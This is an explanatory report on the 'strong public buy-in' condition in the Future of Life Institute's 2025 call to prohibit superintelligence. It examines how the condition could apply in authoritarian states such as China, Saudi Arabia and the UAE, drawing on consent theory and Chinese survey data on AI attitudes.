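# Public support as a condition for building superintelligence: how it could apply to authoritarian states

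## The demand for public buy-in and the states it would have to cover

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far surpass people at nearly every kind of mental work. Several leading AI companies say they intend to build it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on its development until two conditions are met, one of which is public support. Tens of thousands of people have signed it. The statement does not explain how that condition could apply where people can neither vote their government out nor safely criticise it, as in China and the monarchies of the Persian Gulf.

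The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (the Statement) calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, not lifted before there is" both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (the safety condition) and "strong public buy-in" (the buy-in condition).

The preamble that people signed describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A system that beat every living mathematician but could not run a negotiation would not meet this standard. The Institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses a looser standard of outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, which a system could meet a good deal earlier.

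The Institute had made a similar call in March 2023, for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. That May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the AI commentator thezvi, places the new text between those two, as more prescriptive than the sentence about extinction and much narrower than the pause. Neither earlier text made public approval a condition.

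The public buy-in condition is easy to overlook. On 22 October 2025, the day the Statement was launched, Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) opened with a summary that mentioned only the safety condition. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the best-known signatories, described the Statement as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", in a comment reprinted in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. By that description, a developer who had satisfied the scientists would be free to build superintelligence, but the text Russell signed also requires public buy-in.

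### Whose public, and who would ask it

The Statement does not define "public", "strong" or "buy-in". The best clue to what the organisers meant is the evidence they published with it. Hardin writes that superintelligence "sorely lacks" public buy-in and cites a new poll, so the Institute evidently thinks a survey can detect buy-in. The polling firm, Bryson Gillette, surveyed 2,000 adults in the United States online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025).

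The launch included three results from that poll. Fortune (2025) reported that 5% of respondents supported the current, largely unregulated development of advanced AI, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable. A test of buy-in would need to know how many people would want superintelligence built once it was safe, which none of these figures measures. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, went further and said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. He appears to have subtracted the 5% from 100, which would count everyone who was unsure as an opponent. A government that wanted to show public support could count the same people as supporters.

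Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, complained in the same release that no developer had been "asking humanity if this is OK", and added that the Institute had asked. The Institute had surveyed only Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. It was open about this, and the title of its write-up, the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), names the country, but Aguirre's statement extended the survey to humanity. The petition's signatures don't measure world opinion either. The Future of Life Institute counts 71,390 of them, including 5,000 that came through the campaign group Ekō. Some Chinese scientists signed, but people who choose to sign a petition are not a sample of any public.

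Suppose that American support for building superintelligence rose to 70% and stayed there. If each country can lift the ban for itself, American companies could then go ahead without people in Brazil or Kenya having any say, although they would face the same danger, including the human extinction that the drafters list among their concerns. If there is a single worldwide ban, the American majority settles very little, and somebody has to find out what 1.4 billion Chinese people think. The wording doesn't show which reading is right, since the drafters wrote of one prohibition and one public and named no country. They also didn't say who would impose the ban, measure support for ending it or announce that the support was strong enough.

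"Strong" is just as undefined. It could mean a bare majority in one survey, two-thirds in several surveys over some years, a referendum, or a vote in parliament. A commenter on thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire and the printing press to the cellphone, had ever met the Statement's two criteria. Probably none has, in that people didn't wait for public approval before, for example, printing books. The drafters could answer that printing books carried no risk of killing everyone. That is a fair reason for a stricter rule, but it doesn't establish how much support is enough. Meeting the threshold also wouldn't oblige anyone to lift the ban, because "not lifted before" sets only a minimum condition.

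Some of the Statement's defenders think this vagueness is harmless. But Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, objected that any concrete version of the policy would be much less pleasant to sign, because enforcing it would take an enormously powerful global authority. Tegmark replied, in the exchange that thezvi reports, that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is far easier to regulate. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, acknowledged that it is not a detailed policy proposal and said that much work remained. thezvi agrees, and thinks the Statement's purpose is to show people who oppose a rush to superintelligence how many others do too.

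Tegmark's analogy works well enough for the safety condition but is weaker for buy-in. Legislators could set the end of childhood at fourteen or sixteen without the children's agreement, and an inspector could then check a birth certificate. With buy-in, whoever defines it also decides whose agreement counts and how to detect it. In an authoritarian state, the same government that may want superintelligence built would make those decisions.

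Kokotajlo also recalled hearing colleagues at OpenAI say they needed to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level), or people would be angry and stop the company from building it. Public buy-in of this sort is approval that the developer sets out to produce, and a state that controls the press has better means of producing it than any company.

The Future of Life Institute repeated the condition a few months later in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is datelined New Orleans, 26–28 January 2026. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, announced the declaration on 4 March. One of its roughly thirty principles repeats the Statement almost word for word, though scientists must now agree that superintelligence "can" be built safely, where the Statement had "will". It again requires "strong public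 buy-in" without defining it. But another principle, under a heading on the concentration of power, requires "democratic support, not unilateral corporate or government decree" for decisions about AI's role in work, society and civic life.

If that principle explains what buy-in means, a government's announcement that its people approve would not be enough. The principle and the clause on superintelligence can be read together because they appear in the same document and the move to superintelligence would surely transform work and society. However, the drafters had the words "democratic support" available and did not use them in the clause on superintelligence, and the people who signed the Statement in 2025 had not agreed to the later wording. The narrow reading is plausible, but nobody has committed to it.

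### What makes a state authoritarian

For this question, a state is authoritarian if its people cannot remove their government through free and fair elections. Many states that hold elections are still authoritarian. The V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) Institute at the University of Gothenburg classifies the world's states using ratings from more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, with 57 of the autocracies classed as electoral and 35 as closed.

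In an electoral autocracy, more than one party competes for control of the executive, but freedom of expression, freedom of association and the fairness of the vote are too limited for the contest to be real. Russia, Türkiye and India are in this group. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty election for the executive and also lacks these basic freedoms. The difference matters for public buy-in because an opposition party could in principle campaign against superintelligence in an electoral autocracy but not in a closed one. Even a skewed count would register some of that party's voters.

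Nord and colleagues class China, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and the four other Gulf monarchies as closed autocracies. In a commentary in the same volume, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the breakpoints between categories arbitrary, because the underlying scores are continuous and two countries on either side of a line may be very alike. This objection has little force for China, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, because Nord and colleagues mark borderline cases and none of the three is marked. On V-Dem's index of liberal democracy, China and Saudi Arabia are in the bottom tenth of all countries and the UAE is in the next tenth up.

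The objection is stronger when measured by population. By V-Dem's figures, 74% of the world's people live in autocracies, but that includes India, which has more than a sixth of the world's population and which some observers would class differently. Closed autocracies alone hold 28%, or 2.3 billion people, well over half of them in China, so a buy-in condition that exempted these states would leave out more than a quarter of the world's people. Countries also change category, so a rule that depended on regime type would need checking every year. In 2025 Bangladesh became a closed autocracy, and the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, dropped from liberal to electoral democracy.

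The two Gulf states are closed autocracies, where the public has little opportunity to give or refuse its support. In Saudi Arabia, the king appoints both the government and the assembly that advises it. The UAE is a federation of seven hereditary rulers who choose a president from among themselves. Its Federal National Council has forty members, half of them elected by a list of voters that the rulers approve, and it can advise but not legislate on its own. Both countries matter here mainly because they host, or plan to host, large amounts of the computing that companies use to train and run advanced AI.

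### The Party, the government and the companies in China

China matters because it has its own AI developers. Companies do most of the work there, both large internet groups such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and younger firms such as Moonshot AI, Zhipu and DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund. They compete with one another, answer to investors and largely choose their own research.

The Chinese Communist Party governs China without competing against other parties for power. It appoints the people who run the ministries, the courts, the army and the main state-owned firms, and its leader, Xi Jinping, is also head of state. The government under the premier carries out policy set by the Party's leadership. Citizens vote directly only for the lowest levels of the people's congresses, and the national congress is chosen through a chain of indirect elections. In 2023, it gave Xi a third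 term as president by 2,952 votes to none.

The Party influences private companies through cells inside them and through shares bought by state funds. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which is both a Party office and a government regulator, reviews AI chatbots before companies may offer them to the public. When the authorities disliked the direction of Ant Group, a finance company linked to Alibaba, they halted its stock-market launch in November 2020, two days before it was due. A Chinese company could therefore begin work towards superintelligence on its own initiative, but it could hardly finish against the wishes of the Party's leaders, who do not face voters.

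If the buy-in condition requires a public that is free to publish, organise and vote against superintelligence, China, the UAE and Saudi Arabia can never meet it as they are now governed, however much their people want superintelligence, and the ban would last there as long as the regimes do. If the condition does not require a free public, any government can declare it met whenever it likes by commissioning a poll, publishing the result and silencing anyone who disputes it.

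## What public buy-in means where people cannot vote or speak freely

"Buy-in" could mean support, consent, acquiescence or legitimacy. Suppose a government plans a new airport. Support is a favourable attitude, so a woman who hopes to see the airport open supports it even if she never tells anyone. Consent is an act by which one person permits another to do something that would otherwise be wrong. A farmer who signs a contract letting the state build on his field consents, even if he hates airports and signs because he needs the money. Acquiescence is not resisting a decision, whether or not one supports it. A neighbour who thinks the airport is a mistake but pays the tax for it and keeps quiet has acquiesced. Legitimacy is the rightfulness of a power or decision. The airport is legitimate if the body that approved it had the right to do so, even if most neighbours object.

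A government without elections can most easily point to acquiescence as evidence of public support, because an absence of protest is easier to see than people's opinions. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains, a state may hold effective authority because enough people go along with it, and still have no right to rule. Counting protests cannot settle either of the questions that *Critical Responsiveness* (2025), an essay on the same subject, separates: why people put up with power, and whether they should.

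### Silence, belief and permission

The English philosopher John Locke held that people can consent to a government tacitly, and later writers have often taken living in a country as a sign of such consent. David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, replied that a person can give implied consent only if he thinks the matter depends on his choice. He argued that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages cannot freely choose to leave his country. Hume wrote that we might as well say a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, though others carried him aboard asleep and he would drown if he left. If superintelligence endangered everyone, even people with money and passports would be in the peasant's position, because they would have nowhere to go.

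Hume also noted that in England's Revolution of 1688–89, a majority of some seven hundred men settled the succession to the throne for nearly ten million people. He did not doubt that most of the ten million accepted the result willingly, but they had been given no choice, and the new regime punished anyone who refused to submit.

He did not conclude that such governments have no authority. He thought consent was the best foundation for a government, but so rare that there had to be some other. He also thought that people cannot live securely without government. That second point does not apply to superintelligence, which people have always lived without. Even if a state can justify governing without its people's consent, it still has to explain why it should not ask for their consent to build superintelligence.

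The sociologist Max Weber treated power as legitimate when the people involved believe that it is. Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, called Weber's influence on the subject an almost unqualified disaster. He argued that power over people is legitimate "because it can be justified in terms of their beliefs", rather than because they believe it is legitimate. His example is Britain's electoral system, which lost legitimacy as the parties' shares of seats in parliament drifted away from their shares of the vote. This happened before the public noticed, because British people believed in representation and were getting less of it. Beetham sets three tests: power must follow established rules, beliefs shared by rulers and ruled must justify those rules, and the ruled must have expressed consent through some public act.

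Under Beetham's test, a survey alone cannot establish buy-in. Suppose most Chinese people told a pollster that the Communist Party had every right to build superintelligence. Beetham would still ask whether the project could be justified by what those people care about. If they cared more about their children's survival than about national prestige, a project with a serious chance of killing everyone would fail his test, however high its approval rating.

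Beetham also gives the Party some support, because he doesn't think consent requires elections. Oaths of allegiance, negotiations with a ruler and mass participation in a political movement have all conferred legitimacy in societies that recognised them. However, he doesn't count the absence of open protest as consent, since coercion can also keep people obedient. Mass participation also commits nobody to anything in the future, and it confers less legitimacy when people join in to advance their careers. A rally for a national AI programme this year would therefore be weak evidence of public consent to the system that the programme produced five years later.

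Medical ethics has the most developed account of what makes consent valid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the person must be capable of deciding, sufficiently informed, and acting voluntarily. Coercion normally means threatening to make someone seriously worse off unless she agrees, but medical practice applies a stricter standard for voluntariness. If a doctor asks her own patient to join a study, and he fears worse care if he refuses, many people in the field would call his consent involuntary even if the doctor made no threat. A citizen of a state that jails critics is in much the same position when a stranger phones to ask her opinion of a government programme.

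In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) distinguish consent that only satisfies an institution's rules, which they call effective consent, from consent that is a person's autonomous authorization. A patient authorizes an operation only if she understands what she is authorizing and that she is authorizing it. People who answer opinion polls usually think they are giving an opinion, not authorizing what they are asked about. A government could write its own rules for measuring buy-in and follow them exactly without anyone having authorized anything.

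Unlike a patient, a single citizen cannot have a veto. Governments change traffic rules, which affect more lives than most operations do, without asking each driver. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several things that raise the standard of consent in medicine: higher risk, greater impact, more controversy about values, and a practitioner who has a conflict of interest and no supervisor. If the Statement is right about the dangers, superintelligence would rank very high on risk and impact. A state that wanted it for its own power and answered to no independent court would also have a severe conflict of interest and little or no supervision.

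### The four parts of buy-in

These arguments suggest that public buy-in, in its full sense, has four parts:

- people hold a favourable view of building superintelligence;
- they are informed;
- they can express the opposite view safely;
- their refusal would change the decision.

This breakdown is the report's own, and the Future of Life Institute has not endorsed it. The favourable view is simply support. Information and safety come from the medical account of valid consent, and the power to refuse comes from Hume's point about choice and from the idea of authorization. Being informed means that people can find the main facts and criticisms if they look. It can't require every citizen to understand machine learning, or no public would qualify. Safety and the power to refuse are separate. Immanuel Kant, for example, insisted that people be free to publish their criticisms of a ruler, but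 denied that they had any right to overthrow him, even if he was unjust.

If 80% of a country's people want superintelligence, their support may well be real even if the newspapers have printed only its benefits. Beetham observes that even regimes with almost total control of information have failed to make people believe official messages, because people check what they hear against their own experience. But nobody has any experience of superintelligence, so a censor can probably distort opinion about it more easily than opinion about food prices. The reason people are ignorant also matters. Medical ethicists accept consent to a new drug whose side effects nobody has discovered yet, but not consent that a doctor obtained by hiding known ones. In the same way, a public could be informed even if experts were unsure how dangerous superintelligence was, but not if censors had removed the evidence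 that experts were worried.

If most people oppose the programme but nobody dares to say so, they have acquiesced without favouring it, so there is no buy-in, however loosely the term is defined. Yet an outsider may see the same quiet streets, and even the same poll results, as in a country where people approve. The opponents may not know how many others share their view. Hume describes a usurper whose followers may wish for his fall but do nothing, because none of them knows what the others intend. Approval given out of fear does not count as buy-in, and fear also prevents anyone from checking whether other people's approval is sincere.

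The power to refuse is the hardest part of public buy-in for an authoritarian ruler to grant, and also the easiest to dismiss as a formality. A ruler might lift censorship, let critics campaign and hold an honest referendum in which 70% vote to build superintelligence, but have already decided to build it whatever the result. The vote would then authorize nothing, even though the majority got what it wanted, and voters would have no protection if they changed their minds. Development could take years, and an accident halfway through might cut support from 70% to 30%. The public could not then withdraw its consent and stop the project, the way a patient normally can with an invasive treatment.

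Trust in a ruler is harder to judge, because everyone relies on someone else's judgment for some decisions. Most people who approve of a vaccine have not read the trials, and patients sometimes ask a medical team or a village elder to decide for them. Bioethicists are usually wary of blanket permission for whatever the doctor thinks best, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such a waiver as fairly easy to accept when the patient can cancel it. A public that supported superintelligence because it trusted its leader could meet a similar standard if it knew about his failures as well as his successes and could take the decision back. People in a closed autocracy seldom learn about their leader's failures and have no regular way to take the decision back, so their trust doesn't amount to permission, even if it is sincere and he deserves it.

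### The strict and lenient readings

On the lenient reading of the buy-in condition, a favourable view is enough. On the strict reading, all four parts must be present.

The lenient reading fits the organisers' use of a poll, since polls measure attitudes. It also has some philosophical support. In *Legitimacy as Affirmation*, Song argues that citizens who affirm their state in effect license it to use coercive power over them, and he distinguishes affirmation from consent. If affirmation can license police and prisons, perhaps it can license a research programme. But the best argument for the lenient reading is respect for the people concerned. A Chinese engineer who has thought about superintelligence for years and wants it built has an opinion worth as much as a Canadian's, and ignoring it because she lives under censorship would silence her further.

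A defender of the strict reading can agree that a citizen's opinion counts and still deny that her government may use it as permission. Her approval is weak evidence of permission when the state runs the schools and press that help to shape it. The organisers' use of a poll doesn't settle the matter either, because a valid refusal requires less than valid permission does. In medicine, a patient's "no" usually stands even when she knows too little to give a valid "yes". A simple survey could therefore be enough to show that buy-in is missing but not that it is present.

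The main argument for the strict reading is that a government could otherwise manufacture the required public opinion, and the condition would then restrain nobody. The obvious objection is that China could not meet the strict version under its current system of government, so its leaders would have little reason to meet even part of it.

That reply is a good reason to treat the four parts as matters of degree, as philosophers already treat voluntariness and Beetham treats legitimacy. A ruler who stopped censoring criticism of superintelligence would bring his country closer to buy-in without holding an election, though it would still fall short. The strict reading remains the better account of what it would take for a public to give permission. Under the lenient one, support from the censored public and the trusting public would count, and so would support from the frightened public whenever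 a pollster failed to detect the fear.

A government might try to avoid the choice by claiming that its people would agree if they knew what its officials know. Kant tested laws in a similar way, by asking whether everyone could have consented to them. The philosopher John Simmons objects that hypothetical consent shows at most that an institution is justified, and that only actual consent can make it legitimate. His objection is stronger here because the Statement already has a separate safety condition. If "the people would agree, because it is safe" counted as buy-in, the buy-in condition would add very little to the safety condition.

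### Whether elections authorize superintelligence

Democracies arguably do not meet the strict standard either. Their voters choose between candidates who each stand for dozens of policies, so a vote for one of them is hardly a vote for superintelligence. In the United States, private companies are pursuing superintelligence without having asked voters. Beetham adds that elections are a less free choice than they look, since people who don't vote are still subject to whoever wins.

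Elections give representatives general authority that voters can take back. This authority lets representatives decide most things, but does not let them abolish the next election. It falls short of authorizing superintelligence, and it could mean very little if a company finished building before the next election or if legislators never took up the question.

So the objection narrows the gap considerably on the power to refuse, because democracies have the means to refuse but have not yet used them on superintelligence. It hardly narrows the gap on whether people can object safely. Americans who want superintelligence banned can found an organisation, publish a petition and run candidates, and the Future of Life Institute has already done the first two. The United States would fail the strict test today, but Congress could put the question to an open vote without changing the form of government.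 For China to pass, the Party would have to let its opponents organise and then accept defeat if they won.

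## What surveys of Chinese opinion on AI can show

On the lenient reading of the buy-in condition, a favourable view of superintelligence would be enough. Pollsters have mostly asked Chinese people about AI in general, and their answers are among the most favourable in the world. The best-known figure comes from Ipsos, a polling company that surveys adults in about thirty countries each year. In its 2025 round, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* draws on, Ipsos questioned 23,216 adults between 21 March and 4 April. It asked whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". In the essay *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems*, Zilan Qian reports that more than 85% of Chinese respondents agreed, compared with fewer than 45% of Americans, but questions what such answers mean.

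Ipsos's figure for China was already 78% in 2022, the highest of any country polled, according to *Survey* (Corvino and Li 2024), an article on Chinese students' views of AI. Stanford HAI reports that it has since risen by nine percentage points. However, according to a footnote in the Stanford volume, Ipsos supplied the Chinese data for 2025 and may not include them in its own published reports, so outsiders may find it hard to check how Ipsos chose those respondents.

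Other pollsters have also found large gaps between China and the United States. In a survey published in 2025, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG asked 48,340 people in 47 countries about AI at work, and Qian gives the results for China. Edelman, a public relations firm, asked people whether they trusted their own government to do the right thing, and the bank Morgan Stanley asked how often they used AI. The Slovenian news site 24ur repeated both results from CNN in *Zakaj Kitajsko manj skrbi distopija umetne inteligence kot ZDA?* ("Why does an AI dystopia worry China less than the US?"). Ipsos (2026) has since repeated its survey, and S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) covers adults who use the internet.

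| What respondents said | Pollster | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | Ipsos, 2025 | over 85% | under 45% |
| AI products make them excited | Ipsos, 2026 | 83% | 33% |
| They would trust AI's output and share information with it at work | Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 | 73% | about half |
| They intentionally use AI | Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 | 88% | about half |
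| They use AI at least once a week | Morgan Stanley, 2026 | 80% | 54% |
| AI might replace their job | S&P Global, 2026 | about half | about half |
| They trust their own government to do the right thing | Edelman | 86% | 39% |

Chinese and American respondents gave similar answers only on jobs. The gap in trust may explain part of the gap in optimism. A 22-year-old business student in Beijing told CNN that the government was fully capable of handling AI's risks. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, thinks many Chinese people expect the state to step in if anything goes seriously wrong. People who reason this way may know as much about the dangers as anyone else but expect the state to deal with them.

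The samples are probably better educated and more urban than China as a whole. Stanford HAI gives this warning about the Melbourne survey, which ran online, and particularly about its samples from emerging economies. The differences between countries remained, however, after the researchers controlled for age and education. These surveys are unlikely to include an elderly farmer who has never used a chatbot, but he would be in as much danger from superintelligence as a programmer in Shenzhen.

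China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) that 69% of Chinese people think AI's benefits outweigh its risks, at least sixteen points below the Ipsos figure from the year before. Perhaps "risks" sounds worse than Ipsos's "drawbacks", or perhaps Xinhua's sample was broader. Xinhua named no pollster, date or sample size, so it is impossible to tell. If a government announced public support for building superintelligence with so little detail, other countries would have to take the claim on trust.

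Some international polls leave out China. The consultancy Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and respondents in 11 of them saw China as the leader in AI, but the firm did not poll in China (Chen 2026, *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*). Stanford HAI's chart of how far people trust their own government to regulate AI also omits China. The nearest substitute is Edelman's question about trust in government generally, but people may trust officials to run the railways and still doubt that those officials could control superintelligence.

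### The pause letter and the student poll

All but one of the rows in the table are about AI that people already use or soon might. Someone can enjoy a translation app and still not want a machine that outperforms all humans. Questions about stopping or slowing development are more relevant to the buy-in condition, and researchers have asked at least two Chinese samples about the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause.

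The Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organisation run by the scientist Zeng Yi, asked people about pausing AI development. Corvino and Li report that 27.4% of participants supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and 5.65% supported a six-month pause in all research on large AI models. But 90.81% supported requiring an ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services. A framework is easier to agree to than a pause, because the framework has no stated drawback. Corvino and Li don't give the sample size or say how the Center recruited participants.

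Corvino and Li ran the other survey themselves, from 18 to 20 April 2024. They questioned 1,028 students, about half at Peking University and half at Tsinghua University, the two most prestigious in China, through online forums open only to current students. Of these students, 35% favoured "pausing the development of large-scale AI systems for at least six months worldwide", 43% opposed it and the rest were neutral or unsure. Support was much higher in the American polls that Corvino and Li cite for comparison, at 51% in one and 58–61% in another, depending on the wording. Those polls were about a year older, though, and AI had changed a good deal in between.

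About 80% of the students agreed that "AI will do more good than harm for society", while 7.5% disagreed. Most (85.3%) also agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI. A majority (60.7%) disagreed that "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", while about a quarter agreed.

Half of the students expected AI to become more intelligent than humans, but only 17% thought it could threaten the human race, and 64% rejected the idea. When they ranked possible causes of human extinction, AI with the wrong goals came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. If these students approved of building superintelligence, most of them would be approving of something they considered safe. The Statement's drafters list human extinction among their concerns, so any disagreement with the students about whether to build superintelligence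 would start with a disagreement about how dangerous it is. The students' opposition to a pause is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people who see no danger have little reason to want one.

Corvino and Li warn that students at two elite universities cannot represent China as a whole, so the poll is a poor guide to public opinion. It is more useful as a guide to the views of a future elite, which may matter disproportionately because many of these students will go on to influential jobs.

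None of these surveys asked ordinary Chinese people whether anyone should build superintelligence, or whether governments should prohibit it. The closest is another survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, which asked about "strong AI", a term that covered artificial general intelligence, human-level AI and superintelligence. Of its participants, who were students and scholars in fields related to AI, 76% thought strong AI was achievable, most of them not before 2050. This does not show whether they wanted it built, or what the general public thinks.

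### Whether people tell pollsters what they think

Corvino and Li promised the students anonymity but collected their IDs on WeChat, China's main messaging app, to pay them between 3 and 20 yuan each. A student who worried about the authorities therefore had some reason to answer carefully. On both political questions, about state regulation and about cooperation with the United States, the majority gave the answer the government would prefer.

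The students may still have been sincere. In one of the American polls that Corvino and Li cite, 70% of respondents supported federal regulation of AI, though they had no reason to please the Chinese government. The students also chose surveillance or loss of privacy as their most worrying AI risk more often than any other, which seems unlikely if they were trying to please a state that films its streets and monitors the internet.

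In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran called this problem preference falsification, which means stating a view in public or to a pollster that differs from one's private view, because of social or political pressure. Suppose 60 of the 100 people in a village dislike a new mine, but the village head wants it and each of the 60 expects trouble for complaining, so all 100 praise it. Each opponent hears 99 neighbours praising the mine, concludes that he is nearly alone, and becomes less willing to speak. Kuran used the idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Once a few people protested safely, others joined them, and apparent support for the regimes collapsed within weeks. A government that relied on falsified support for superintelligence could lose it just as fast, possibly after the system was running.

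Researchers can look for preference falsification with a list experiment, a survey method that estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without any respondent revealing their own. If the Party made superintelligence a national goal, a pollster could estimate how many people really support it by dividing 1,000 people at random into two groups of 500. The control group would see four harmless proposals, such as longer library opening hours and more high-speed trains, and each person would say how many they support but not which ones. The treatment group would see the same four plus a fifth, building superintelligence, and also give only a number. If someone in that group answered "three", the pollster could not tell whether superintelligence was one of the three.

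Suppose the control group's average is 2.10 and the treatment group's is 2.75. The pollster assigned people at random, so both groups should like the four harmless proposals about equally, and the fifth must account for the extra 0.65. Only supporters of superintelligence add one to their count for that proposal, so about 65% support it. If 92% of a similar sample said yes when asked directly, about 27% appear to have claimed a view they did not hold.

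This privacy makes the estimate much less precise. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 0.063. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so real support could be anywhere from 53% to 77%. Asking 500 people the direct question would give a margin of about 2 points. Reducing the list experiment's margin to 3 points would require roughly 8,500 people in each group.

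The method can also produce errors that a larger sample doesn't fix. A respondent in the treatment group who dislikes all five proposals would have to answer "zero", which reveals that he opposes superintelligence, so he may say "one" instead. People also tend to undercount when a list is longer. If the extra length alone lowered the treatment average by 0.10, real support in the example would be 75%, and the pollster would have attributed ten percentage points to fear when they were due to miscounting.

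In China, list experiments have found much less support for the government than direct questions have. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States*, ran four in an online survey and found gaps of 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, note that support routinely exceeds 90% when people are asked directly. In their list experiments, support was between 50% and 70%, which they consider an upper limit because some people may still have been too afraid to answer honestly.

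The results were different in Russia. In *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues used list experiments from early 2015 to estimate support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, within ten points of the result from direct questions. Their list experiments between 2020 and 2022 put his support 10 to 20 points below ordinary polls. But they also ran placebo lists, whose extra item nobody had a reason to lie about, and the results suggested that undercounting had lowered the estimates. They cautiously concluded that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested.

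People in an authoritarian state do not necessarily lie about their ruler, and undercounting may explain part of the gap in China, though it would have to be severe to explain all 25 points. Subtracting 25 points from Edelman's 86% would still leave about 61% of Chinese respondents trusting their government, compared with 39% of Americans. This calculation is only illustrative, because Edelman asked different people a different question, but it suggests that fear alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two countries.

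Questions about AI products are probably safer for Chinese respondents to answer than questions about the Party. Someone who tells Ipsos that a chatbot makes them nervous risks very little. But the Party's leadership already treats AI as one of eight technologies critical to modernising the country. If superintelligence became a national project, criticising it might feel like criticising the Party, and direct polls would be least reliable when the government most wanted to cite them. A list experiment could still give a rough estimate if the authorities let someone run it and publish the result.

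### Enthusiasm and the fear of being left behind

Honest survey answers can still be misread. Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues that much of what outsiders take for Chinese enthusiasm about AI may be fear of missing out on it. Her essay, first published in the magazine Asterisk, traces this fear to the 1990s, when the government exposed state-owned firms to the market. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs. In Tiexi, a district of the north-eastern city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers were laid off. Their employers had also provided housing, medical care and pensions, so they lost much more than their wages, and nobody had asked them whether the reform should happen.

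Meanwhile, people on the south-east coast were getting rich. Officials described the reforms as inevitable, and many people came to blame those who had lost their jobs for failing to adapt. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, the feeling that each new opportunity is the last and that anyone who misses it will be left behind for good. Qian thinks it has since spread well beyond the north-east. People saw learning English this way around 2000, and learning to code this way in the 2010s. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses, and in 2026 retirees and office workers queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, despite official warnings about its security.

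Qian objects that questions about benefits, trust or willingness to accept AI can't separate excitement from a belief that AI is coming anyway. She cites figures showing that 95% of Chinese respondents were willing to accept AI and 49% expected it to replace jobs. If she is right, people can agree that AI has "more benefits than drawbacks" while expecting to lose their jobs to it, because they think refusing to use it would be worse. Qian also thinks people may call AI beneficial because they believe it is good for the nation, even if it harms them. She compares this with the view of the economist Huihua Nie, who likened the 1998 reforms of state-owned firms to major surgery that the patient needed to survive.

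Some of the survey evidence fits her account. S&P Global found that Chinese adults were about as likely as Americans to think AI might take their jobs, although they were far more positive about AI overall. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 79% of Chinese respondents said they did not always trust AI tools but used them anyway, the highest share among the Asia-Pacific markets Ipsos compared. This is fairly weak evidence of fear. It could mean that people use AI because they feel they must, but most people also use weather forecasts without always trusting them.

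Other answers are harder to reconcile with the idea that people are thinking mainly of the nation. Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately, so a respondent can report both, and many in India and Thailand do. In 2026, 79% of Indians were excited and 63% were nervous. Ipsos describes both countries as just as positive as China but much more nervous. In the 2025 round, too, Chinese respondents were among the most excited in the world, and fewer than half were nervous. Stanford HAI also reports that 78% of them expected AI to save them time, a personal benefit, against 56% worldwide, and that they were more hopeful than most about its effect on their own jobs.

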